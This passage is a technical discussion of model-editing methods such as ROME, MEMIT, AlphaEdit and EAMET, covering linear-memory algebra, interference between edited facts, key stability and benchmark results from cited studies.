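The 2022 scores are lenient because the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one, even if the model would actually answer something else. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits by having models answer questions from CounterFact, zsRE and QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions taken from three ordinary question-answering datasets. For QAEdit, they edited in the correct answers to questions each model had got wrong.

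They compared two ways of scoring. The usual editing test feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each prediction. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first name wrong, the test supplies "Horacio" and still gives credit for "Coppola". It also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so anything wrong after that doesn't count. In the realistic test, the model writes freely until it stops, and another language model judges the answer. These are the results for single edits with a corrected version of ROME, in per cent:

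| Model | CounterFact, usual | CounterFact, realistic | QAEdit, usual | QAEdit, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 99.6 | 83.6 | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-7b | 96.5 | 86.6 | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3-8b | 99.9 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 69.1 |

Rank-one edits still work on these models, but much less reliably than you would expect from the older scores. On paraphrased CounterFact prompts, ROME succeeded in 42% to 49% of realistic tests. The usual test, which feeds in the answer, gave similar rates (42% to 47%), so feeding in the answer cannot explain the gap to the 96.4% reported in 2022. The models differ, but a large part of the gap probably comes from the older scoring rule, which compared only two probabilities.

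ROME also lost much of its advantage over fine-tuning. One fine-tuning method scored 61.1% on QAEdit with Llama-2, slightly above ROME, and outperformed ROME on paraphrased QAEdit questions in all three models. Yang and colleagues found few side effects from single edits, but their check on QAEdit used unrelated questions, which can miss damage to similar subjects. ROME may therefore still be more precise.

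Other tests check whether the model still recalls a new fact when the prompt makes that harder. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) made 120 edits in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. ROME succeeded on every original prompt and on about 80% of paraphrases. It did poorly on two measures that use prompts casting doubt on the new fact. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, it scored 0.36 and 0.07 in GPT-2 XL and 0.03 and 0.41 in Llama-2.

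*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found something similar in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. ROME had 100% efficacy and scored at least 95% on paraphrases. Yet the original answer resurfaced in contexts chosen to bring it back, in 27% to 62% of cases on one measure and 40% to 76% on another. The edit had evidently added a new answer without removing the old one.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that single ROME edits, using false facts based on Wikidata, reached only 30% reliability in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one type of failure in which the reasoning brings in knowledge that conflicts with the edit. It also tested edits about whole events, which involve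 more than one triple, and found that most weight-editing methods did poorly even with a single edit.

The newest model in these tests is from early 2025 and the largest is Qwen2.5-14B, so the results are weak evidence of how well rank-one edits would work in the largest models of 2026.

### What a successful edit shows about storage

Meng and colleagues wrote that inserting a fact with both generalisation and specificity would demonstrate a fine-grained understanding of how the model stores facts. But the editing formula is valid for any matrix, as we have seen, so it would work equally well if that understanding were wrong. We can even derive it without mentioning stored values, by asking for the smallest change to the matrix's present outputs:

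minimise ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The solution is again W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with the same Λ. Bau and colleagues began with this kind of objective, the average squared change in a layer's output, before they introduced the associative memory.

For example, the arbitrary matrix W = [[1, 2], [3, −1]] from the last section returns (1, 3) for the key (1, 0) and (2.2, 1) for (0.6, 0.8). Changing the second key's value to (−1, 0) gives Ŵ = [[1, −2], [3, −2.25]], which returns (−1, 0) for the second key and still returns (1, 3) for the first. The edit is as clean as it was for the least-squares memory, even though W was not built to store any associations.

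We also learn little about the matrix from high efficacy. The search for v* normally continues until the later layers predict the new object with high probability, and the edit then makes the matrix return v* when given k*. The edit therefore has to succeed as long as the key in the test prompt is close to k*.

The paraphrase score is more informative, but mainly about the later layers. When the subject comes before the relation, rewording the relation doesn't change the key, so the matrix returns the same v*. Whether the model then gives the new answer depends on how later layers use that vector. Success suggests that these layers can extract an attribute such as a city from an MLP's output, which the linear-memory model requires. But it isn't evidence that the model got the old city from that MLP.

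The three scores also don't test other attributes of the edited subject. A value that made the model answer "Rome" to every question about the Eiffel Tower, including its height and its architect, could score perfectly. The penalty D discourages this only for what follows "Eiffel Tower is a". The texts that Meng and colleagues collected show signs of such damage. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

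An edit can even work through a part of the network that normally plays no role. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a small network that turns a number x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third activation. Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the part of its activations along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from a run on 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit changes the output just as changing the input to 5 would, but it does so through the second activation, which is zero on every ordinary input.

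Something similar happened when GPT-2 Small completed sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone, so the right ending is "Mary". The sentences came in pairs that differed only in which name appeared first. Changing one direction in the hidden activations of a single MLP removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Replacing all of that MLP's activations with those from the other sentence did not reduce that preference, so the MLP did not normally carry the information.

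This was an intervention on activations, but a rank-one edit can have the same effect. If an intervention adds a vector d to the MLP's output for the key k, adding dkᵀ/‖k‖² to the output matrix does the same. A value v* found by gradient descent could therefore steer later layers along a path that the model does not use for real facts. One could check this by comparing v* with the layer's outputs for subjects that really have the new attribute.

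### Edits at many layers and in other matrices

If facts were stored where causal tracing finds its largest effects, we might expect edits to work best there. Hase and colleagues found that tracing results predict almost nothing about whether an edit to GPT-J succeeds. This finding is less decisive because nearly all edits at layer 6 succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The choice of layer may also explain so much of the variation mainly because edits in the last layer do worse than all the others. But the researchers got the same result with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, and with the zsRE dataset.

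They also looked for a kind of edit whose success depended more on where tracing located the fact. Besides inserting false facts, they erased known facts, strengthened them, and changed the answer to whatever the model gave when they added noise to the subject. They also trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which closely matches what causal tracing measures. They tried ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Across all combinations, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to answer correctly despite the noise, but even then, ignoring the tracing results and editing an early or middle layer worked better.

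An edit can suppress an answer without removing the stored fact, by writing a value that leads later layers to make that answer less likely. This may explain the result for erasure, which is the most surprising because removing a fact would seem to require finding it. Hase and colleagues suggest that one layer can override what others contribute, and that many layers could store a given fact although only some of them do.

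Meng and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, so they would expect edits to work at many layers. If they are right, the results on layers don't count against the linear-memory model. But if an edit works wherever a fact could be stored, its success can't show where the fact actually is.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applied ROME to Mamba-2.8b, a language model without attention or MLPs. Each of its blocks has three large matrices. W_a feeds the part that carries information between tokens, W_g produces a gate that multiplies the result entry by entry, and W_o maps the product back to the running state. On 2,000 CounterFact records, editing any of the three achieved high overall scores across a range of early and middle layers.

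Location still mattered. Edits to W_g and W_o generalised worse after about layer 43, roughly where states at the subject's last token stopped affecting the answer. Edits to W_a generalised poorly in the early layers, and edits to W_g failed abruptly at some middle layers. W_o gave the best results overall. It is also the closest counterpart to an MLP's output matrix, since it multiplies a gated vector and the result is added to the running state. The average pattern therefore fits the tracing results fairly well, but Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test whether tracing predicts the best location for editing an individual fact. Tracing failed to predict this in GPT-J.

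The edits to W_a and W_g are a problem for any attempt to infer where a model stores facts from where an edit can insert them. The outputs of these matrices pass through further nonlinear steps before they reach the running state, so they are not values in the linear-memory model's sense. Yet the same formula can insert a fact into either matrix. Either all three matrices store facts, or an edit can insert a fact into a matrix where the model does not store such facts.

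An experiment on a different behaviour supports the second explanation. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, the heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked far better than random ones. But when they optimised the intervention for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They also found that, of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each about as effective alone as fine-tuning all the heads.

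Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and a model may have many more ways to become truthful than to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so the result may not carry over fully to facts in MLPs. But ROME also optimises its intervention, by searching for v*, so comparing it with edits at random locations is a sensible test too. Edits at the subject's last token do work better than edits at other tokens, though the way keys are formed could explain this. No single layer stands out nearly as clearly, since ROME worked well at almost every layer of GPT-J that Hase and colleagues tested.

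## Measure interference between stored pairs

An edit's side effects are better evidence of how the matrix stored the old fact than the edit's success, which is weak evidence. In a linear memory, the two keys and the key covariance C determine how much an edit at one key changes the output for another. We can therefore calculate the expected interference and compare it with what happens to language models after many edits.

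### The interference coefficient

ROME's edit at key kᵢ adds the matrix Λ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ to W. Write δᵢ for the new value minus what W returned for kᵢ before the edit, so that Λ = δᵢ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ). The output for another key kⱼ then changes by

Λ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ = p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ

where

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

This is the interference coefficient, the fraction of an edit at kᵢ that also appears in the recall of kⱼ. Verma and colleagues used the same ratio to compare languages.

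In the memory with keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), editing the value at the second key leaks 0.6 of the change to the first and 0.8 to the third. Leakage is not symmetric, because the denominator depends on which key is edited. An edit at (1, 0) leaks only 0.3/0.82 = 0.37 of the change to (0.6, 0.8), compared with 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in the other direction.

The denominator also fixes the total leakage. If C is the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys, the squared coefficients from kᵢ to all the other keys add up to

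1 / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) − 1

For the second key this is 1, which equals 0.36 + 0.64. The denominators of all n keys add up to d, so their average is d/n. When there are many keys per dimension, a key with an average denominator has a typical coefficient of about 1/√d, however the keys are arranged. For GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 entries, that is about 0.008.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the formula to a sequence of edits. After N edits, the output for kⱼ has moved by

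p(k₁, kⱼ) δ₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ) δ₂ + … + p(k_N, kⱼ) δ_N

If kⱼ is itself one of the edited keys, only the edits after its own count, so the earliest edits suffer the most.

Hu and colleagues conclude that interference grows linearly with the number of edits, but the growth depends on the directions of the changes that the edits make to another key's output. If the directions are unrelated, the squared lengths of the changes add up, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of edits. With coefficients of 0.008, 100 unrelated edits to GPT-J would change another key's output by about 8% of the size of one edit, and 10,000 edits by 78%. If all the changes pointed the same way, 100 edits would be enough to reach 78%.

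Some evidence suggests that the changes do align. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) reports that successive edits to models that process both images and text came to modify the same small set of weights. The changes were mostly positively correlated, so they accumulated instead of cancelling.

### Overlap between facts in eleven models

Hu and colleagues measured p in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, three Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They randomly selected 128 CounterFact facts that all the models completed correctly, and took the keys at the subject's last token in every layer. They estimated C from Wikipedia. They computed a 128 by 128 table of coefficients for each layer, and the shape of the coefficients' distribution had settled before the sample reached 128 facts.

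In every layer of every model, some pairs of different facts had nonzero coefficients. The distribution had a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so most pairs hardly overlapped while a few overlapped strongly. Hu and colleagues summarised this shape with kurtosis, the average fourth power of deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. Hu and colleagues interpret higher kurtosis as weaker superposition, where superposition means storing more items than there are orthogonal directions.

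They measured overlap in whitened space because the editing formula contains C⁻¹, so the whitened overlap determines leakage. In the last layer of the two Llama-3 models, whitened keys were mostly at angles close to 90 degrees to each other, while the original keys showed no such tendency. One likely reason is that the original keys share a component that whitening shrinks.

Whitening alone would produce much of the peak at zero, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that models tend to store facts in orthogonal directions. Random keys in d dimensions have coefficients of about 1/√d, which falls as models get wider, from 0.018 in GPT-2 Small to 0.008 in GPT-J. The result is still informative, because subjects' keys could have been much more alike than keys from general text, and most were not.

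The largest coefficients may reflect spelling more than facts. In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts had a coefficient of 1.00 in both directions, and the next highest value was 0.13. These included Vladimir Mayakovsky with Vladimir Bukovsky, and "Windows 8.1" with "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues suggest that such facts are closely related. However, GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the embedding of the current token. Any two subjects that end in the same token have identical keys there.

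These few pairs can also account for the high kurtosis. If 14 of the 16,256 coefficients between different facts were 1 and the rest were zero, the kurtosis would be about 1,160. It would be lower if the other coefficients were larger, as we would expect in a narrower model. Kurtosis may therefore rise with model size because the other coefficients shrink while the same few pairs remain, at least in the first layer.

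### Whether overlap explains the collapse

Dozens or hundreds of successive ROME or MEMIT edits can ruin a model. Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason. In their only editing experiment, they applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, and the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it had forgotten them. They did not test whether the facts with the largest coefficients failed first, or whether models with less overlap tolerated more edits. The study therefore shows that overlap and collapse occur in the same kind of model. The algebra also shows that edits to one layer could not disturb that layer's other outputs without overlap, but it does not show that the measured overlap is large enough to destroy the model.

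There is also reason to doubt that overlap is enough. Each ROME edit moves the weights to the closest matrix that recalls the new pair, with distance measured by the squared change in the outputs for the old keys. If some matrix W′ would store every edit in the sequence, then by Pythagoras's theorem no edit can move the current matrix further from W′, so the total drift never exceeds twice the initial distance to W′. Such a matrix exists whenever the edited keys are linearly independent, which is possible for up to 16,384 edits in GPT-J. W′ may be far away if nearly identical keys need different values, but a linear memory with fixed keys and targets has no mechanism for runaway growth.

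Real editing sequences show such growth. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that the norm of one edited GPT-J matrix rose from 105.51 to 20,946.66 over 10,000 edits. The paper attributes the collapse to damage in the matrix's dominant singular directions, and protecting those directions greatly reduced the growth. Another possible cause is feedback. Each edit changes the model that computes the next key and target value, so errors can compound. This would be a failure of the assumption that keys and values are fixed, not of linear recall.

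### MEMIT: store many edits at once

MEMIT replaces ROME's strict condition with a second error term. Let K and V hold the old pairs and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. MEMIT chooses the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

Since WK = V for the layer's own outputs, the solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ holds the residuals, the changes we want at the new keys. (This leaves out the weight on the old pairs described earlier.)

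For a single edit at (0.6, 0.8) in the three-key memory, this formula makes only a third of the requested change. It also changes the output at (1, 0) by 0.2 of the request and the output at (0, 1) by 0.27. MEMIT's edit is smaller but in the same direction, so these unwanted changes are still 0.6 and 0.8 of the change made at the edited key.

Solving for several edits together does make a difference, but it can move some of the interference from the new pairs to an old one. Suppose we want to change the outputs for (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) by the same vector δ. If ROME makes the edits one after the other, the second edit also changes the first output, for a total change of 1.38δ. A joint solution with a very large weight on the new pairs changes both outputs by exactly δ. But it also changes the output for the old key (0, 1) by 0.5δ, compared with 0.21δ for the two successive edits.

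When MEMIT edits six layers, the first closes a sixth of the gap, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the formula to the output matrix of attention. Causal tracing on 1,000 prompts had found strong effects of attention in roughly the first five layers of Qwen2.5-7B. If attention also stores facts there, coefficients from the MLPs alone measure only part of the interference.

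### AlphaEdit: write in unused directions

If no old key had a component along some direction, we could change how the matrix acts on that direction without affecting any old output. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts edits to such directions. It computes the eigenvectors of C, keeps those with very small eigenvalues, and builds a projection P from them. Every edit then has the form ΔP. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, ΔPK would be zero and the old outputs would not change.

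The term for the old pairs is then unnecessary, and AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The second term keeps the change small, and the third protects the keys K_p of earlier edits.

Our three-key memory has no unused direction, so AlphaEdit could not edit it. If the only old key were (1, 0), the direction (0, 1) would be unused. AlphaEdit could then edit the value at (0.6, 0.8) through that key's second entry, 0.8, without changing the output for (1, 0).

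Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in real models, so Fang and colleagues treat any direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 as unused. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and used the lenient scores from 2022. In Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. In GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored 99.8%, MEMIT 98.6% and ROME 57.5%.

These results suggest that keys from ordinary text leave many directions nearly empty, and that subjects' keys still have usable components along those directions. In the linear-memory model, a trained layer would then have room for new pairs even though it has far more keys than dimensions. But AlphaEdit avoids the directions that carry most of the layer's ordinary output, so its success is weak evidence about how training stored the old facts.

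The protection was also incomplete. In Llama-3-8B, the neighbourhood score fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% afterwards. Subjects similar to the edited ones probably also have components in the supposedly unused directions, too small to matter in an average over Wikipedia but large enough for the edits to partly affect these subjects.

Protecting more domains leaves less free space for an update. *MuEdit* considers edits in several domains, such as facts, safety and sentiment classification. An update that protects two domains has to lie in the directions that neither domain uses. *MuEdit* measures the loss of free space with an index that is 0 if the smaller of the two domains' free spaces is fully preserved and 1 if none of it is left. To reduce the loss, it reorders the domains and, when the conflict is too large, stops protecting the weaker directions of one domain.

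### Sequential edits that match a batch

We can test the overlap explanation directly by changing only the rule for adding the same facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with up to 10,000 edits in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, whereas batch editing still worked at 10,000.

They then derived a sequential rule that gives the same matrix as a batch. Let A be C plus the outer products kkᵀ of all edited keys, including the new one. With equal weights on old and new pairs, the rule is

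W ← W + (v − Wk) kᵀA⁻¹

This is the delta rule with an extra factor of A⁻¹, so it accounts for how earlier edits have already changed the new key's output. To match the batch exactly, the keys and residuals must come from the original model, which prevents damage from earlier edits from affecting later ones. The guarantee covers one edited layer, or several layers with independent objectives.

Liu and colleagues also derived upper limits on the size of the weights when keys and residuals are bounded. The limit grows linearly with the number of edits if the rule ignores earlier edits, logarithmically if it only protects their keys, and not at all for the new rule. In experiments on four models, with one edit per step, the rules ranked in the same order of stability. When the new rule made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the norm of the first edited layer rose from 170 after 1,000 edits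 to 212 at the end, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%.

The edited model gave the new answer to 91.3% of the original prompts but to only 49.0% of paraphrases. The paraphrase score was already down to 54.4% after 1,000 edits, so accumulated interference did not cause most of this weakness on paraphrases.

These results suggest that overlap alone is not enough to cause collapse. The stable and unstable runs used the same facts, so the original overlaps between their keys were also the same. Overlap still matters, since A⁻¹ is meant to correct for it, but a linear memory can take thousands of overlapping edits without collapsing if the rule handles them properly. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports a related result for editors that share a normalisation step. They collapsed immediately without it, but with it successive updates became nearly orthogonal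 and stayed bounded in size.

### EAMET: choose values that fit the keys

The remedies so far change the matrix and take the new values as given. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, change the values instead. After a batch edit, the change in the output for key i is a mixture of the residuals of all the edits:

βᵢ₁r₁ + βᵢ₂r₂ + … + βᵢₙrₙ

The weight βᵢⱼ is the whitened overlap of keys i and j, with the new keys included in the covariance. Ideally βᵢᵢ would be 1 and all the other weights 0, but this is impossible when there are more keys than dimensions.

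The mixture can still be correct if the residuals are related in the same way as the keys. Suppose we edit all three keys of the example at once and ignore any other old pairs. The change at the second key is 0.3r₁ + 0.5r₂ + 0.4r₃. The second key equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the third. If the residuals follow the same relation, r₂ = 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₃, the mixture equals r₂, so the matrix makes all three changes exactly in only two dimensions.

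EAMET cannot choose residuals this freely, because each one must still make the model predict the new object. It adds two penalties to the search for each value that push the cosine similarities between residuals toward those between keys, with extra emphasis on the most similar keys.

Dai and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits at once in six models. Their test was stricter than AlphaEdit's, since the new answer had to be the model's top prediction even after a random five-token prefix. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with the length of each model's keys:

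| Model | Entries in a key | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | EAMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11,008 | 25.0 | 0.5 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 11,008 | 62.1 | 22.5 | 89.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13,824 | 48.0 | 3.0 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 93.8 | 59.0 | 93.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 18,176 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 90.1 | 83.2 | 90.5 |

MEMIT did well in the three models with the longest keys and much worse in the others. A linear memory would behave this way, because 10,000 edits come closer to the limit of d arbitrary pairs when keys are short. But the difference in success between Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B is far too large to be explained by a 4% difference in key length, so other differences between the models must matter too. With 15,000 edits, slightly more than the number of entries in a Llama-3-8B key, MEMIT still succeeded on 87.6% and EAMET on 91.2%. We should not expect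 a sudden collapse at d edits, because that limit applies only to exact recall.

Dai and colleagues attribute the failures to misalignment, which they measure by comparing the distributions of the two sets of similarities. They also check individual facts, which Hu and colleagues did not. After 200 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B, they tested the ten best-aligned and the ten worst-aligned facts with five-token prefixes. The success rate was 94% for the best-aligned facts and 46% for the worst-aligned.

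Misalignment explains the differences between models much less well. MEMIT's edits had a higher total misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B (18,498) than in Llama-2-7B (11,506), yet MEMIT succeeded far more often in Qwen. The scores may not be comparable across models, but they can't explain this ranking as they stand.

EAMET's results suggest that how much a matrix can hold depends as much on the values as on the keys. The capacity limits in the earlier sections assume that the values are unrelated to the keys. If training gives similar subjects similar values, a trained MLP could store more pairs than those limits allow, and much of the interference between related subjects would be harmless.

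### Replace the whole MLP

Nobody knows the full list of facts stored in a real language model. Garcia and colleagues avoided this problem by using a one-layer transformer that recalled 16,384 book–author pairs through a separately trained MLP. They gave some of the books new authors and compared three editors with a method they call MLP swapping, which replaces the old MLP with a new one trained on the complete revised list and leaves the rest of the transformer unchanged.

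The overall score is the harmonic mean of success on the edited facts, success on their paraphrases, and accuracy on the unedited facts:

| Method | Score, 2% edited | Score, 10% edited | Edited facts correct, 10% edited | Unedited facts correct, 10% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0.834 | 0.001 |
| MEMIT | 0.729 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.924 | 0.550 | 0.482 | 0.766 |
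| MLP swapping | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

At 10%, ROME wrote most of the new facts but destroyed nearly all the old ones, while MEMIT preserved the old facts but wrote almost none of the new ones. AlphaEdit's results fell between the two. Garcia and colleagues had tuned each editor for the best overall score, so poor settings are unlikely to be the main reason for these failures.

A linear memory plausibly explains the decline. The keys in this MLP had 512 entries, so changing only the output matrix can set arbitrary exact values for at most 512 keys, even if the other facts don't need to be preserved. Editing 2% of the facts means 328 edits, which is below this limit, but editing 10% means 1,638. The MLP also stored 16,384 keys, or 32 per dimension, which leaves little unused space for AlphaEdit. A second experiment used a mathematically constructed MLP whose keys had 1,024 entries.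 When 10% of the facts were edited, the best editor scored 0.847, while swapping stayed above 0.98.

Swapping needs the complete list of facts, so comparing it with the editing methods is not a fair test of practical methods. But its success shows that an MLP of the same size can hold the revised facts, so a lack of total capacity does not explain why the editing methods failed. Swapping can change the keys as well as the output matrix.

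The trained keys may already store part of the information about the facts. The MLP's output matrix is 256 × 512. With random keys and values, the best matrix of that size would hold only about 11,000 pairs for top-1 retrieval, even by the more generous of the two formulas given earlier. The trained MLP recalled 99.98% of 16,384 pairs, which suggests that training had shaped the keys to suit the facts. A linear memory with fixed random keys cannot adapt its keys in this way.

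## Check whether each subject has one stable key

A transformer recomputes a subject's key at every mention, so the key can vary. For the linear-memory model to hold, every mention of the Space Needle must produce nearly the same key, and mentions of the Eiffel Tower must produce a different one.

### How to run the check

Choose one MLP layer and a sample of subjects. For each subject, record the hidden activations at the last token of the name while varying:

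1. the text before the name, from nothing at all to several hundred tokens
2. the form of the prompt, such as a statement, a question, or an instruction followed by a question
3. the name itself, such as "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia"
4. the position of the name, at the very start of the text or later on

Words after the name cannot affect the key, so a paraphrase tests stability only if it changes the words before the name. The sample should also include closely related subjects, such as two basketball players, because random pairs make subjects look easy to distinguish.

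The next step is to pick one key per subject as the reference, estimate C from ordinary text, and compute the interference coefficient p (the fraction of an edit at one key that reaches another) from the reference to all the other keys. p should be close to 1 for other mentions of the same subject and close to 0 for other subjects. Averages can hide failures, so the test should compare the lowest values within subjects with the highest values between subjects.

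Plain cosine similarity is easier to compute but can give a very different answer. Suppose a statement about subject A has the key (10, 0, 1) and a question about A has (10, 0, −1), while a statement and a question about subject B have (0, 10, 1) and (0, 10, −1). The cosine is 0.98 between A's two keys and 0.01 between the two statements, which is close to ideal. For these four keys, C is diagonal with entries 200, 200 and 4, and the coefficient from the statement about A is ⅓ both to the question about A and to the statement about B. The results differ because the third entry hardly affects the cosine but makes up a third of each key's squared length after whitening.

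The edit carries over so weakly to the question about A because least squares treats that question as one more old memory to protect.

### Different prompts and different names

Real keys look stable when judged by plain cosine. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the Covariance Trap*) compared keys from statements, questions and instructions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Keys for the same fact had average cosines of 0.88 to 0.92, while keys for different subjects averaged 0.04. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were above 0.84 and about 0.11.

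Whitened overlaps look much worse. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured them in layer 5 of Llama-2-7B for 100 CounterFact facts, scaled so that a subject's overlap with itself is 1. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text reduced the overlap to between 0.2 and 0.9. Replacing the subject's name with one of ten alternatives from GPT-4o-mini, or shuffling its tokens into one of ten random orders, generally reduced the overlap to less than 0.4, sometimes to the level of random keys.

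The results for shuffled names are not evidence against stable keys, because "ia Sloven" does not name anything. The results for long contexts and other names are more worrying, although some of the other names GPT-4o-mini suggested may have been loose descriptions.

The two studies used different models and varied different things, but whitening probably explains part of the gap. Liu and colleagues measured how far an edit's contribution to the layer's output moves when a question or instruction replaces the original statement. For an edit at a single key, this distance is 1 − p times the length of the change that the edit makes at that key. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the average distance from 26.1 to 17.4 in Qwen and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Llama. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of whitening, because replacing C also changes how much weight MEMIT gives to old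 pairs relative to new ones.

Liu and colleagues call this effect a covariance trap and argue that C is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects are already almost orthogonal. In the example above, an edit that replaces C with the identity matrix would carry 98% of the change to the question about A and only 1% to the statement about B. Their editing method drops C, and it preserved unrelated facts about as well as methods that keep it (63.3% against 63.8% for the closest alternative in Qwen). This fits the earlier finding that editing scores are not very sensitive to C.

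### How much overlap an edit needs

Yan and colleagues start from a lemma that the output recalled for any key is a weighted sum of the stored values. The lemma follows from the same algebra as the kernel-memory theorem. An edit therefore leaves the old values in the sum, and the new value has to outweigh them whenever the subject appears under a slightly different key.

They then derive limits on the overlap by assuming that a single attention layer connects the edited MLP to the prediction. In slightly simplified form, let δ be the edit's change at its own key, and let u be the direction in which the output must move to favour the new answer over the old one. Another mention of the subject receives the change pδ. If the new answer needs to gain a score of g, then p(u · δ) must exceed g, and therefore

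p > g / (‖u‖ ‖δ‖) for every mention of the subject

For an unrelated key, let g′ be the lead of its correct answer over the inserted one, and u′ the direction that would reduce this lead. The answer is safe if

|p| < g′ / (‖u′‖ ‖δ‖)

Yan and colleagues present both bounds as requirements, but only the lower one is strictly necessary. An unrelated key can exceed the upper bound and still keep its answer if δ does not point along u′.

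Making δ longer lowers both bounds by the same factor. This helps the edit reach other mentions of the subject but also puts more unrelated keys at risk, so a longer value can't compensate for badly placed keys. ROME seems to rely on long values, because in Llama-2-7B values were much longer after editing than before. This may be why edits often work despite low overlaps. ROME succeeded on 100% of the original prompts, 90% of those with long contexts and 61% of those with other names, but only 13% of those with shuffled names.

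To test whether unstable keys caused the failures, Yan and colleagues trained a small adapter that moves a subject's keys towards the edited key before they reach the output matrix. For names that were not in the adapter's training data, ROME's success rate rose from 62.6% to 75.5%, while the share of related facts that stayed intact fell slightly, from 96.1% to 94.6%. The adapter acts only on keys, so this is good evidence that unstable keys cause many of the failures. However, the adapter can also bring the wrong keys closer together. When EMMET, a related editor, was used on Qwen2-7B, success on new names rose from 70.5% to 89.2%, but the share of intact facts dropped from 92.5% to 76.4%.

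### Subjects that resemble each other

Keys for closely related subjects can overlap a lot. Liu and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" in Qwen2.5-7B. When they edited the model to output that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also attributed the iPhone 11 to him, whether or not the formula included C.

Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys overlapped most with those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended at "Kobe", and the closest for the BMW Z3 was one that ended at "Toyota Celica". The overlap for Jordan was 3,899 before scaling. If C was the average of kkᵀ, as is usual, a typical key in this model has an overlap of about 11,000 with itself, so roughly a third of an edit to Jordan could reach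 Kobe. These are the worst cases found, but even a search this large would be unlikely to find a fraction much above 0.06 if the keys were random.

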